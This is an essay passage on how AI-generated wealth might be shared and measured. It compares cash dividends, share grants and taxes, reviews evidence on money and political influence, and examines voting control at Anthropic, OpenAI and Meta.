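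These figures are good evidence about when households spend the dividend but poor evidence about who eventually saves it, because Kueng measured the jump in spending when the payment arrives. A poor family that spreads its dividend evenly over the year may spend all of it and show hardly any jump. A rich family can spend the whole cheque in October because careful planning would gain it so little, less than a day's consumption a year by Kueng's estimate. The figures are therefore poor evidence against the worked example, in which the poorer households spend the cash and the richest one saves it. If instead A saved its whole 1 and E spent its whole 1, the consumption Gini would stay at 0.29.

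Guettabi found no rigorous study of how the dividend affects people's debts. The fund held $65 billion in April 2019, roughly $89,000 per resident, but none of it is counted in Alaskans' measured wealth.

### Payments that keep up with capital

Alaska's dividend has lost some of its effect on poverty since 2000 because it has not kept up with inflation, as Berman notes. AI would increase this risk, since a payment could rise faster than inflation and still fall far behind the income of people who own capital.

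Suppose capital income in the five-household country grows ninefold while wages stay the same, raising the capital share from 25% to 75%. Without any gift from E, the income Gini would rise to 0.60. If E had promised each household a fixed payment of 1, the Gini would be 0.59. If the payment rose in step with capital income, to 9 per household, the Gini would be 0.54, still much higher than today's 0.40 because the gift covered only a tenth of the country's capital.

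This is the main reason Growiec and colleagues favour some policies over others. They surveyed the leading proposals and asked which would still reduce inequality once AI could do all essential work. They expect that nearly all income would by then go to the owners of physical capital such as computer chips and robots, so only a policy that gives people part of that capital, or part of what it earns, would have a lasting effect.

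| Policy | Inequality in what people own | Inequality in income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, paid out equally in cash | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build computing hardware and robots, with the proceeds paid out equally | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land, paid out equally | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption, paid out equally | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
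| Tax on the use of AI models, paid out equally | Unchanged | Unchanged in the long run |

The last row may surprise people who favor taxing AI. Growiec and colleagues accept that a "token tax" could reduce inequality at first, possibly by more than a general tax on capital, because so few people own the AI companies. But as software becomes cheap, the tax would fall on a shrinking part of the economy.

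Payments under the cash policies also have to rise automatically with capital income, as income from shares does. A legislature has to write that link into law and keep it there, and Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases. They also think owners would have more to gain from hiding capital or moving it abroad if the state taxed it than if the public already owned part of it.

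They make one doubtful claim, that an equal payment is neutral for inequality when you leave out the tax that funds it. The payment leaves the variance in dollars unchanged, but their measure divides each income by the average, which the payment raises. If every household in the example received 1 from outside the country, the variance would fall from 0.63 to 0.59 and the Gini from 0.40 to 0.39. They do mention in a footnote that the Gini would move slightly.

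The ranking comes from a theoretical framework without estimated sizes, so it shows the direction of each policy's effect but not how much of each policy a country would need. It also depends on full automation. If people remained essential to some work, share grants would still reduce inequality, but inequality would also depend on how skills and wages were distributed.

### Choosing between cash and shares

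The simplest argument for cash is that people know what they need. Trammell and Ho compare the choice between cash and shares to the choice between giving the poor money and giving them food stamps. People can use a cash dividend to buy shares if they want them, or to repair a car that has broken down.

People can also need a large sum quickly. Maureen, another recipient in the OpenResearch trial, spent two weeks in intensive care and owed $25,000 after insurance. She paid much of it with savings meant for a first home. If she had received the same money as shares she couldn't sell, they would have added to her wealth, but she couldn't have used them to pay the hospital. Share grants are also a slow way to replace a wage, because at a yield of 5%, a worker who has lost a $50,000 salary would need $1 million of shares.

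Some AI shares, including Anthropic's, pay no dividend. If E's 100 had been in such a company, the share grants would still have lowered the wealth Gini to 0.62, but they wouldn't have changed anyone's income or consumption. A foundation or public fund, though, could sell a few shares each year and pay people the proceeds.

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue for giving people assets before AI makes a few owners very rich. Assets can grow and be passed on to children, whereas people who live on transfers depend on others continuing to pay. By the time a country needs a large basic income, they say, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid the taxes that would fund it. They point to the GI Bill, which helped American veterans pay for education, homes and businesses after the Second World War.

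Growth over a lifetime is a strong argument for shares if the owner reinvests every dividend. A grant of $20,000 that earned 7% a year after inflation would then be worth about $152,000 after 30 years. But the poorer households in the worked example spend their dividends, and a household that invested its cash payments in the same shares would earn the same return. So compounding is a reason to prefer shares only if people would otherwise save too little, which the OpenResearch results suggest many would, or if they can't buy the best investments themselves. Trammell and Ho raise the second possibility, since private companies often take money only from large investors. A public fund would solve that access problem as well as share grants would, perhaps more cheaply.

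Shares are harder to withdraw than cash, but how much harder is less clear. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut that year's dividend roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. He couldn't have taken half of everyone's shares so easily, but a government that wanted the money could raise taxes on share dividends. Cash payments have also lasted better than the pessimists suggest. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose work employers don't value highly, above all the old. Alaska's dividend has shrunk in real terms but survived for more than forty years, partly because almost every voter receives it.

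The biggest practical risk with share grants is that people sell. Suppose the five households are allowed to sell, and A, B and C each sell their 20 to E and spend the money. E pays out of other investments that earned the same 5%, so its wealth and income don't change. But A, B and C return to their old wealth and incomes. The wealth Gini rises from 0.62 to 0.68, and the income Gini from 0.38 to 0.39. In the early 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs almost at once for very little.

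Growiec and colleagues conclude that the effect on inequality would collapse if people could transfer their holdings. Trammell and Ho suggest that a government might also restrict borrowing against future basic income payments, as American law already does for Social Security, and share grants would need a similar rule. But to a household, a share it can never sell or borrow against is a promise of future dividends. It differs from the public fund's promise mainly in who could break it and, if the share carries a vote, who gets to use that vote. Yet the table at the start of this section gives the two promises wealth Ginis of 0.62 and 0.68.

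Some proposals don't fit either category. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that Altman, long a supporter of basic income, now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send out "universal HIGH INCOME" cheques, which are plainly income. An allowance of computing power could count as consumption if someone used it to plan a holiday, as income if they sold it, and as something close to capital if they ran a business on it. Two families with identical allowances could therefore rank differently on every measure, and statisticians would need to know how each family had used its allowance.

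## Wealth and political influence

If a law created the public fund in the five-household country, household E would have reason to want it repealed. E gave up shares that paid 5 a year and gets back 1, so it loses 4 a year, which is worth 80 at a return of 5%. E could spend any amount less than 80 of its 700 on getting its shares back and still come out ahead. The other four households would each lose a payment worth 20, but A owns nothing and B owns 10. Any household that paid for a campaign to save the fund would also bear the whole cost and get a quarter of the benefit.

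So someone who cares only about living standards may still have to care about wealth. The argument has four steps:

1. Very rich people pay for election campaigns, lobbying, media companies and policy research.
2. This spending changes what governments do.
3. Governments decide, through taxes and benefits, who gets the gains from AI.
4. A commitment that makes consumption more equal but leaves large fortunes alone may therefore not last.

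The economist Paul Krugman holds a version of this view in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026). He describes concentrated American wealth as both a cause and an effect of low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement, and thinks the America of the 1950s would have contained the harm from AI much better. But great fortunes do not make redistribution impossible. American wealth was also very concentrated in 1913, when the country adopted a federal income tax, and by 1944 the top rate was 94%. Krugman allows that AI might provoke a pushback.

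### Where the money goes

Adam Bonica, Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal calculated in *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?* (2013) that the 0.01% of American adults who gave the most to political campaigns provided more than 40% of all contributions in 2012. Their share was far smaller in the 1980s. This group is defined by donations rather than wealth, so it leaves out billionaires who gave little or nothing. Still, few people outside the very rich could belong to it. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) reports that some donor networks require yearly gifts larger than the whole income of a family at the 90th percentile, which was about $155,000 in 2022.

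Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, roughly 0.1% of his fortune at the time. The same share of the median American family's wealth is about $200.

AI companies and their investors prepared for the 2026 midterm elections on a similar scale. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and this network supports candidates who want light regulation of AI. Meta set up super PACs of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours stricter rules. Anthropic's promise to keep its public benefit fund out of politics does not cover gifts like this. AI money therefore backed both sides on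 safety rules, but it might not split the same way over a tax on AI shares.

A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because a group that wants allies in Congress will mostly back likely winners. Fairshake, a network funded by cryptocurrency companies, backed 58 candidates in 2024, and 53 of them won. It also spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven. Brown might have lost anyway. The spending may have had more effect on other senators, who could see that opposing the industry might put their own seats at risk, and election results would not show that effect.

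Candidates backed by rich donors can also lose high-profile elections. In the blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires* (2026), the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of New York's mayoral election, which Andrew Cuomo lost despite such backing.

Spreading wealth more evenly would leave much political spending in place, because companies and trade associations pay for most lobbying. If ten million small shareholders owned an AI company, its managers would still lobby for lower taxes on its profits. Changing that would require control of the company, which depends on votes.

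### Whether the money changes policy

The cleanest evidence concerns access to members of Congress and their staff. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its supporters. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the supporters were donors, and told the rest that they were local constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when the supporters were described as donors. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the difference shows an effect of being identified as a donor.

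It is much harder to show that donations change legislators' votes. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of this question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donors' interests. The three concluded that most individual donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

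Karam Kang (2016) estimated that energy companies' lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing only very slightly, yet earned an average return of more than 130% because the policies were worth so much. If a change in the tax law would save an AI founder $50 billion, raising the change's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $50 million. This is a reason to expect more lobbying as fortunes grow, even if lobbyists become no more effective.

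Owning media may be more effective than giving to candidates. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with similar towns without it. The channel raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, enough to decide a close election.

### Gilens and Page, and their critics

The most famous attempt to measure influence directly is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002. For each, they estimated support among Americans at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, scored the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They analyzed the data with regressions, in which a larger coefficient means a stronger link with the outcome.

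| Whose preferences | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| High-income citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Taken literally, the right-hand column means that the average citizen's views make almost no difference once you account for what high earners and interest groups want. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy.

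But the high earners in the study are only at the 90th percentile of income. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could reach that level together. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they found belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but their data cannot test this. The very rich also hold different views from the merely comfortable. When Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013) surveyed 83 wealthy people around Chicago, 35% agreed that the federal government should spend whatever is necessary to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87% of the general public.

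Another problem is that the preferences of middle- and high-income Americans correlate at 0.94, which makes it hard to work out whose views count. Bashir (2015) simulated data with the same structure. In more than 20% of the simulations, the regression gave middle-income citizens a coefficient near zero even though he had set their true influence at about half that of the rich. This criticism mostly fails because the result depends on two steps in his procedure. He kept only the roughly 5% of simulated datasets that resembled the real data in certain ways, and he shrank the true effects before estimating them. Without these steps, the false zero appears in fewer than 1% of simulations.

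A simple count of who won is harder to dismiss. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle class 87 times (47%). Bashir also reports the 47% figure.

These win rates make the middle look stronger than it was, because most proposals fail regardless of who wants them, and the middle was more often the side opposing change. It opposed 107 of the 185 disputed proposals, and 67 of its 87 wins came when a proposal it opposed did not pass. Congress and the other authorities adopted 60 of the 185. If they had picked those 60 at random, the middle could have expected to win about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. Proposals that only the rich favoured passed 37% of the time,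 compared with 26% for those that only the middle favoured. The rich had an advantage, but it was far from the total dominance that the coefficient of 0.03 suggests.

The rich did not always use their influence to help themselves. Branham and colleagues found that the proposals the rich got through against the wishes of the middle class included 15 conservative ones and 8 liberal ones, such as wider access to the abortion pill. They found no sign that the rich did especially well on economic questions.

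In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns offered an explanation for why middle-income voters tolerate the system. Even when the rich support a set of policies more than the middle does, both groups tend to like the same policies best, so a government that listened only to the rich would still give the middle much of what it wanted. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting what you want is different from having influence. The difference matters for AI because the middle would be protected only while its interests happened to match those of the rich, and the ownership of AI could make those interests diverge.

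In other work, Gilens used a method that included only policies on which the views of two income groups differed by more than ten points. In 2026 Enns found a fault in this method, which four invented policies illustrate.

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 30% |
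| D | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Between A and B, which the rich like more than the poor do, the chance of passing rises with support among the poor. The same is true between C and D. Across all four policies, however, support among the poor has no relationship with the chance of passing, while 20 more points of support among the rich go with a chance 10 points higher, which makes the government appear to ignore the poor. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's real data.

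That doesn't show that the poor have influence. The views of the rich also rise from A to B and from C to D, so a government that followed the rich and ignored the poor could produce nearly the same table. Enns accepts that these data cannot settle whose opinions count.

Enns also found that policies were more likely to pass when the affluent supported them more than other groups did. Gelman told him that this sounded close to how people had always interpreted Gilens, and that influence must surely rise much further between the 90th percentile and the 100th. Enns agreed about the very rich, but said that a study of the 90th percentile cannot be evidence for that claim.

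Enns is right about that, so Gilens and Page's results should carry little weight in an argument about trillionaires. Their method also cannot detect one of the most likely forms of influence. Pollsters ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing, so if rich donors keep a tax on large fortunes off the agenda, the surveys won't include a question about it.

### Inequality and democratic erosion

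Inequality might also damage democracy without anyone buying influence. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) studied 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020 and found 23 episodes, in 22 countries, in which an elected leader weakened the courts or legislature and also the press or elections.

The study's main measure is the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and transfers. Sweden, with a Gini of 26.4 (on a scale of 0 to 100), had a predicted 4% risk of democratic erosion in any given year. The predicted risk was 8.4% for the United States, with a Gini of 38.4, and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. The link between inequality and erosion held in more than 100 versions of the analysis, including one that compared each country only with itself over time.

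In tests that replaced the Gini with other measures, wealth predicted erosion slightly better than income, and the wealth share of the top 1% predicted it best. The differences were marginal, and the wealth figures for many poorer countries are estimates based partly on income data, so this is not good evidence for choosing wealth over income.

Rau and Stokes also propose a different mechanism from the one in the influence argument. They think inequality makes people feel left behind and sets parties against each other, and voters who hate the other side forgive a leader who bends the rules. Some of these leaders then reduced inequality, as Evo Morales did in Bolivia and Rafael Correa did in Ecuador while weakening democratic checks. If resentment is the cause, cash payments might help more than breaking up fortunes. Alaska's dividend lowered the state's Gini by 2 points on this scale. If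 the relationship is causal, a similar fall for the whole United States would cut the predicted risk from 8.4% to about 7.4% a year, but an observational study cannot establish that it is.

### Whether a consumption commitment would survive

Huang and Manning worry that ordinary people would lose their bargaining power along with their jobs. Governments now need citizens to work and pay taxes, and business owners need workers enough to compromise with them. If AI produces most of the income, citizens would depend on payments from the state instead of funding it through their taxes.

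Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme scenario in which a few AI companies become so essential that they can punish a whole country by cutting off its access, and elites who no longer need educated workers stop supporting public schools or a basic income. He considers this scenario unlikely, and the companies' power depends on their keeping competitors out. Although hypothetical, the scenario shows what would make AI different from earlier sources of great wealth.

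Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, arguing that full automation should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. A government would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage them to work, and voters tend to think inherited capital deserves less protection than wages.

The history of existing programmes suggests that they are more likely to shrink than to be abolished. Social Security has survived the rise in top wealth shares since the late 1970s. Alaska's dividend has also survived, but it has shrunk in real terms. Over the same decades, Congress cut the top rate of federal income tax from 70% to 37%. Household E might never be able to abolish the public fund, but it could probably stop the payments from growing as fast as its own income.

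### A donor who lives modestly

Consumption statistics differ in how they treat political gifts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them in its spending survey as "cash contributions", along with gifts to churches and charities. The OECD's framework treats regular gifts to non-profit bodies as transfers, so they lower the giver's disposable income and do not count as consumption. Meyer and Sullivan's basket of food, housing, fuel and cars excludes political gifts.

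Suppose the founder with $20 billion, who spends $150,000 a year on living, also gives $100 million a year to political groups. Under the OECD's definition, the donations lower the founder's income but leave consumption at $150,000. The American spending survey would count $100.15 million, but it rarely reaches people this rich. A commission that used either source to check whether consumption had become more equal would almost certainly miss one of the most powerful people in the country.

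Adding donations to consumption would still miss much political influence, because it doesn't appear as household spending. When Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, he exchanged one asset for another. A company's gift to a super PAC is an expense of the company and appears in no household's spending. Wealth statistics don't record these uses either, but they do record the money that makes them possible.

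### Which wealth statistic fits the worry

Three hypothetical countries each have 100 million households and $10 trillion of wealth. In country X, half the households own $120,000 each and half own $80,000 each. In country Y, one household owns $1 trillion and the others own about $90,000 each. In country Z, 10,000 households own $100 million each and the others own about $90,000 each.

| | Wealth Gini | Share of the top 0.01% | Largest fortune |
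| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country X | 0.10 | 0.01% | $120,000 |
| Country Y | 0.10 | 10% | $1 trillion |
| Country Z | 0.10 | 10% | $100 million |

All three have the same Gini, which is far lower than that of any real country. Yet politics in Y would be very different from politics in X. American candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $16 billion on the 2024 federal elections, and Y's trillionaire could cover that with a third of one year's return at 5%. Because the Gini doesn't distinguish X from Y, it is the wrong measure for anyone worried about political influence.

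The share of the top 0.01% separates X from the others, but not Y from Z. To match the trillionaire, Z's 10,000 rich households would have to agree on what they wanted and give $1.6 million each. They would probably oppose one another on questions like abortion or AI safety, but most of them would be on the same side about a tax on large fortunes, where their combined share matters more than the size of any one fortune. The top 0.01% share is therefore the better measure of the threat to redistribution, while the size of the largest fortunes is the better measure of how much one person could influence politics on any subject.

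The most useful figure is probably the largest fortunes as a multiple of what a country spends on politics, rather than their size in dollars. If the economy and the cost of campaigning both grew tenfold, a trillionaire would need ten trillion dollars to have the same advantage. Spending limits can also reduce that advantage. British law limited each party to about £34 million of national campaign spending in the 2024 general election, so a billionaire there could not outspend the parties many times over by paying for one of them.

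A commitment that gives assets to poor households lowers the wealth Gini, but it does not reduce the political advantage of the rich unless they pay for the gift. In the share-grant example, household E still has 72% of the wealth. If the Anthropic co-founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their holdings, some of the largest AI fortunes would shrink a great deal. The founders could still keep some political influence, though. American charities cannot campaign for candidates, but they can fund policy research, and a founder who chooses a foundation's board affects which research it funds.

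### Why a flat tax on consumption is not enough

Many economists like the idea of taxing consumption at one rate and paying the proceeds out equally. At a rate of 25%, someone with $125 to spend buys $100 of goods and pays $25 in tax. The tax takes a fifth of any fortune whenever the owner spends it, so it does not discourage saving. Trammell and Patel agree that this would be an efficient tax in a fully automated economy, where growth comes from accumulating capital and taxes that discourage saving therefore do more damage than they do now.

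But the tax would not stop wealth from concentrating. Because it takes the same fraction from everybody, it does not narrow the gap between fast-growing and slow-growing fortunes. The modest founder would pay $37,500 a year on living costs of $150,000. At a return of 8%, the founder's $20 billion would grow to about $940 billion in fifty years. Over that time, the ratio of the founder's wealth to that of an ordinary family that reinvested everything at 5% would quadruple. A family that spent its equal payment each year would save nothing. A few people would end up owning nearly all the capital, even though everyone might live well.

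Trammell and Patel conclude that anyone who opposes concentrated wealth for political reasons needs taxes that take a larger fraction of larger fortunes, counting all the tax the owner will ever pay. A consumption tax with rising rates could do this in theory, but the rich might postpone their spending until a friendlier government cut the rates. They therefore prefer to tax capital, and large inheritances in particular. They acknowledge that this would slow growth, and that it would need international agreement because owners can build their next data centre in another country.

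Measures of inequality can conflict. For example, a minimum spending rule would force rich people to spend part of their wealth every year. This would lower wealth inequality but raise consumption inequality, because the rich would have to consume more. If political gifts counted as spending, the rule would also push billionaires to give more of them.

### Limiting the money directly

If the problem is that money buys elections, a country could more simply limit money in elections and aim its benefit-sharing commitments at living standards.

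The philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities of income and wealth can be just if they benefit the worst off, but he set a stricter standard for political liberties such as voting and standing for office. These must have "fair value", meaning that equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly the same chance of influencing politics regardless of class. On this view, it might be acceptable for someone to have a trillion dollars but not to use it for campaign donations. T. M. Scanlon likewise argued in *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018) that there are several distinct objections to inequality, only one of which is that it makes political institutions less fair. Better election rules could address that objection without reducing wealth inequality.

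Separating the questions would also mean not relying on benefit-sharing commitments for something they do badly. A windfall clause that feeds people is still worth having even if it doesn't change campaign finance. Limits on campaign spending also seem to do some good. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz, Frederico Finan and Carlos Varjão studied spending caps in Brazil's mayoral elections and found that tighter caps brought in more candidates, who were less wealthy on average.

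In the United States, however, the courts have blocked most of this. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed limits on gifts to candidates but struck down limits on campaign spending, and it rejected the idea that the government may restrict some people's speech to make influence more equal. In 2010, a federal appeals court allowed unlimited gifts to groups that spend independently of candidates, which created super PACs. In *McCutcheon* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down the cap on a donor's total gifts to candidates and parties. Rawls complained that countries seldom seriously considered the measures needed to protect fair value. According to Edmundson (2015), in *Roll Over, De Tocqueville*, the United States never does after these rulings.

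Donors also find ways around the campaign finance limits that survive. Congress banned unlimited gifts to national parties in 2002, and within a decade super PACs were collecting them instead. Campaign limits would not have stopped Musk from buying Twitter. Politicians may also be reluctant to pass new limits because they won office under the old ones.

Rawls did not rely on election rules alone. As Huang and Manning note, he preferred what he called a property-owning democracy, in which ownership of capital is widely spread, to a welfare state that leaves fortunes intact and tops up low incomes. He expected large concentrations of wealth to influence politics.

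Britain or Brazil could reasonably cap political spending and aim AI benefit-sharing commitments at living standards. In the United States, however, an effective cap would probably need a constitutional amendment, which requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A tax on very large fortunes might also face a constitutional challenge, but an AI company needs only its shareholders' approval to give away stock, and its founders can give away their own stock without anyone else's approval.

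## Control over AI companies

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the offering price, the gifts would cut their combined fortune by more than $100 billion, but the founders would still cast 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. Wealth statistics don't measure voting power, so someone who wants to lower wealth inequality because wealth brings power over AI could see the statistics improve while the same seven people kept that power.

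Most shares carry cash-flow rights, which are a claim on the company's profits, and voting rights, which are a say in choosing the board and approving major decisions. When every share has one vote, a shareholder's voting rights are proportional to their cash-flow rights, but a company can also issue classes of shares with different numbers of votes.

Suppose a founder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares, each with ten votes, and the other 85 shares have one vote each. The founder has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%. If a simple majority elects the directors, the founder chooses all of them. The other shareholders own 85% of the company and cannot win a vote. In general, a founder who owns a fraction $s$ of the shares, at $v$ votes each, has this share of the votes:

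$$\frac{vs}{vs + (1 - s)}$$

At ten votes a share, anything above one-eleventh of the company (about 9%) is a majority.

People without shares can have control too. A board hires and fires the chief executive, and in some AI companies a trust or a charity appoints the board. Lenders can attach conditions to their loans, a large customer can threaten to leave, and a government can change the law.

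### Counting votes and counting power

Even among shareholders with one vote per share, a bigger holding does not always bring more power. Suppose four people own 45, 30, 15 and 10 of a company's 100 shares, and a motion needs more than 50 votes. Call them P, Q, R and S. Eight combinations of them can pass a motion:

| Winning combination | Votes | Members whose departure would make it lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
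| P, Q | 75 | P, Q |
| P, R | 60 | P, R |
| P, S | 55 | P, S |
| Q, R, S | 55 | Q, R, S |
| P, Q, R | 90 | P |
| P, Q, S | 85 | P |
| P, R, S | 70 | P |
| P, Q, R, S | 100 | nobody |

P appears six times in the last column, and Q, R and S appear twice each. The Banzhaf index is each person's share of these appearances, which is 6/12 for P and 2/12 for each of the others. So Q, who owns 30 shares, has as much power as S, who owns 10. Either can give P a majority, and each needs both of the remaining shareholders to pass anything against P.

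Banzhaf developed the index in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965) and applied it to the county board of Nassau, New York. The six representatives had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest could pass a motion, so the representative with 21 votes could never affect a result. The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some shareholders nearly always agree. It measures the power that the rules give people, which can be quite different from their actual influence.

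The index shows how quickly share grants could stop spreading control. Suppose the AI shares that household E gave up in the five-household country were a whole company, and each household received 20 of its 100 shares. Each would have a fifth of the power. If A sold its shares to E, E would hold 40 and have half the power. If B then sold its shares to E too, E would hold 60 and have all the power. Over those two sales, the wealth Gini would rise only from 0.62 to 0.67.

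### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of stock, and three of them carry no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
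| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The Class F share makes the founders' votes independent of their wealth. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion at the $83 offering price, and the seven founders together own about 10% of the company. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of those shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute that vote either. In Banzhaf's terms, the Class F share has all the power in a general shareholder vote and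 the public has none. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that their votes will usually not affect the result.

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, however, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, so public shareholders decide. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, has the power to elect most of the company's board; the founders do not. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees could at first elect one of five directors, with the number due to rise over time to three. They can now elect four of seven. Anthropic (2026) says that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors in consultation with it. Wealth statistics would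 therefore not capture the trust's considerable formal power.

If the four directors the trust elects voted together, they would control the board. But directors have their own legal duties and need not vote together, and the trust has been slow to fill its seats. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the four seats was empty and that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force. So if the three remaining trust directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have decided the outcome.

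The trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, though he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. If he is right about the filing, the trust can check the founders only while the employees do not side with them.

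Some outsiders without votes could still put serious pressure on Anthropic. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). All of their shares are non-voting Class N stock, so their Banzhaf index is zero. But about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers buying Claude through the marketplaces of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. Amazon and Google also supply some of Anthropic's computing power and compete with it.

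Lenders can also influence AI companies' decisions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts published with Anthropic's IPO filing. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips, and the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% during a contractual "Breach Period". Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Such targets would make it more expensive for Anthropic to delay a model for safety reasons, even without a request from a lender.

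Rijo also found that two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, irrevocable proxies to vote those shares. Wealth statistics no longer count the shares as belonging to any household, even though Amodei still controls the votes.

### OpenAI and Meta

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about a quarter of OpenAI's commercial company. As long as it holds a special class of stock, it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them (California Attorney General (2025)). OpenAI calls this stock Class N, the same name Anthropic uses for shares with no votes.

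The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in many disagreements they would be overruling themselves. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Day to day, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

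The foundation owes much of this power to California and Delaware, which own no shares. Their attorneys general could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and they used that position to get 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the plan, called the result "a substantial improvement" on the company's original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

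Formal powers can also fail when used. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board fired Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The employees won without a majority of votes because the company could not run without them. They would have less of this power if AI did most of their work.

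Household wealth statistics leave out nearly all control over AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI belongs to no household. Sam Altman runs the company but received no shares in its 2025 restructuring, so its growth adds nothing directly to his recorded wealth.

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, is closer to the simple case of one founder with extra votes. According to its 2025 proxy statement, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes, almost entirely through his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and made up about 14% of the company. Rich lists record the 14% fairly accurately because he has to disclose it, but they value a ten-vote share the same as a one-vote share.

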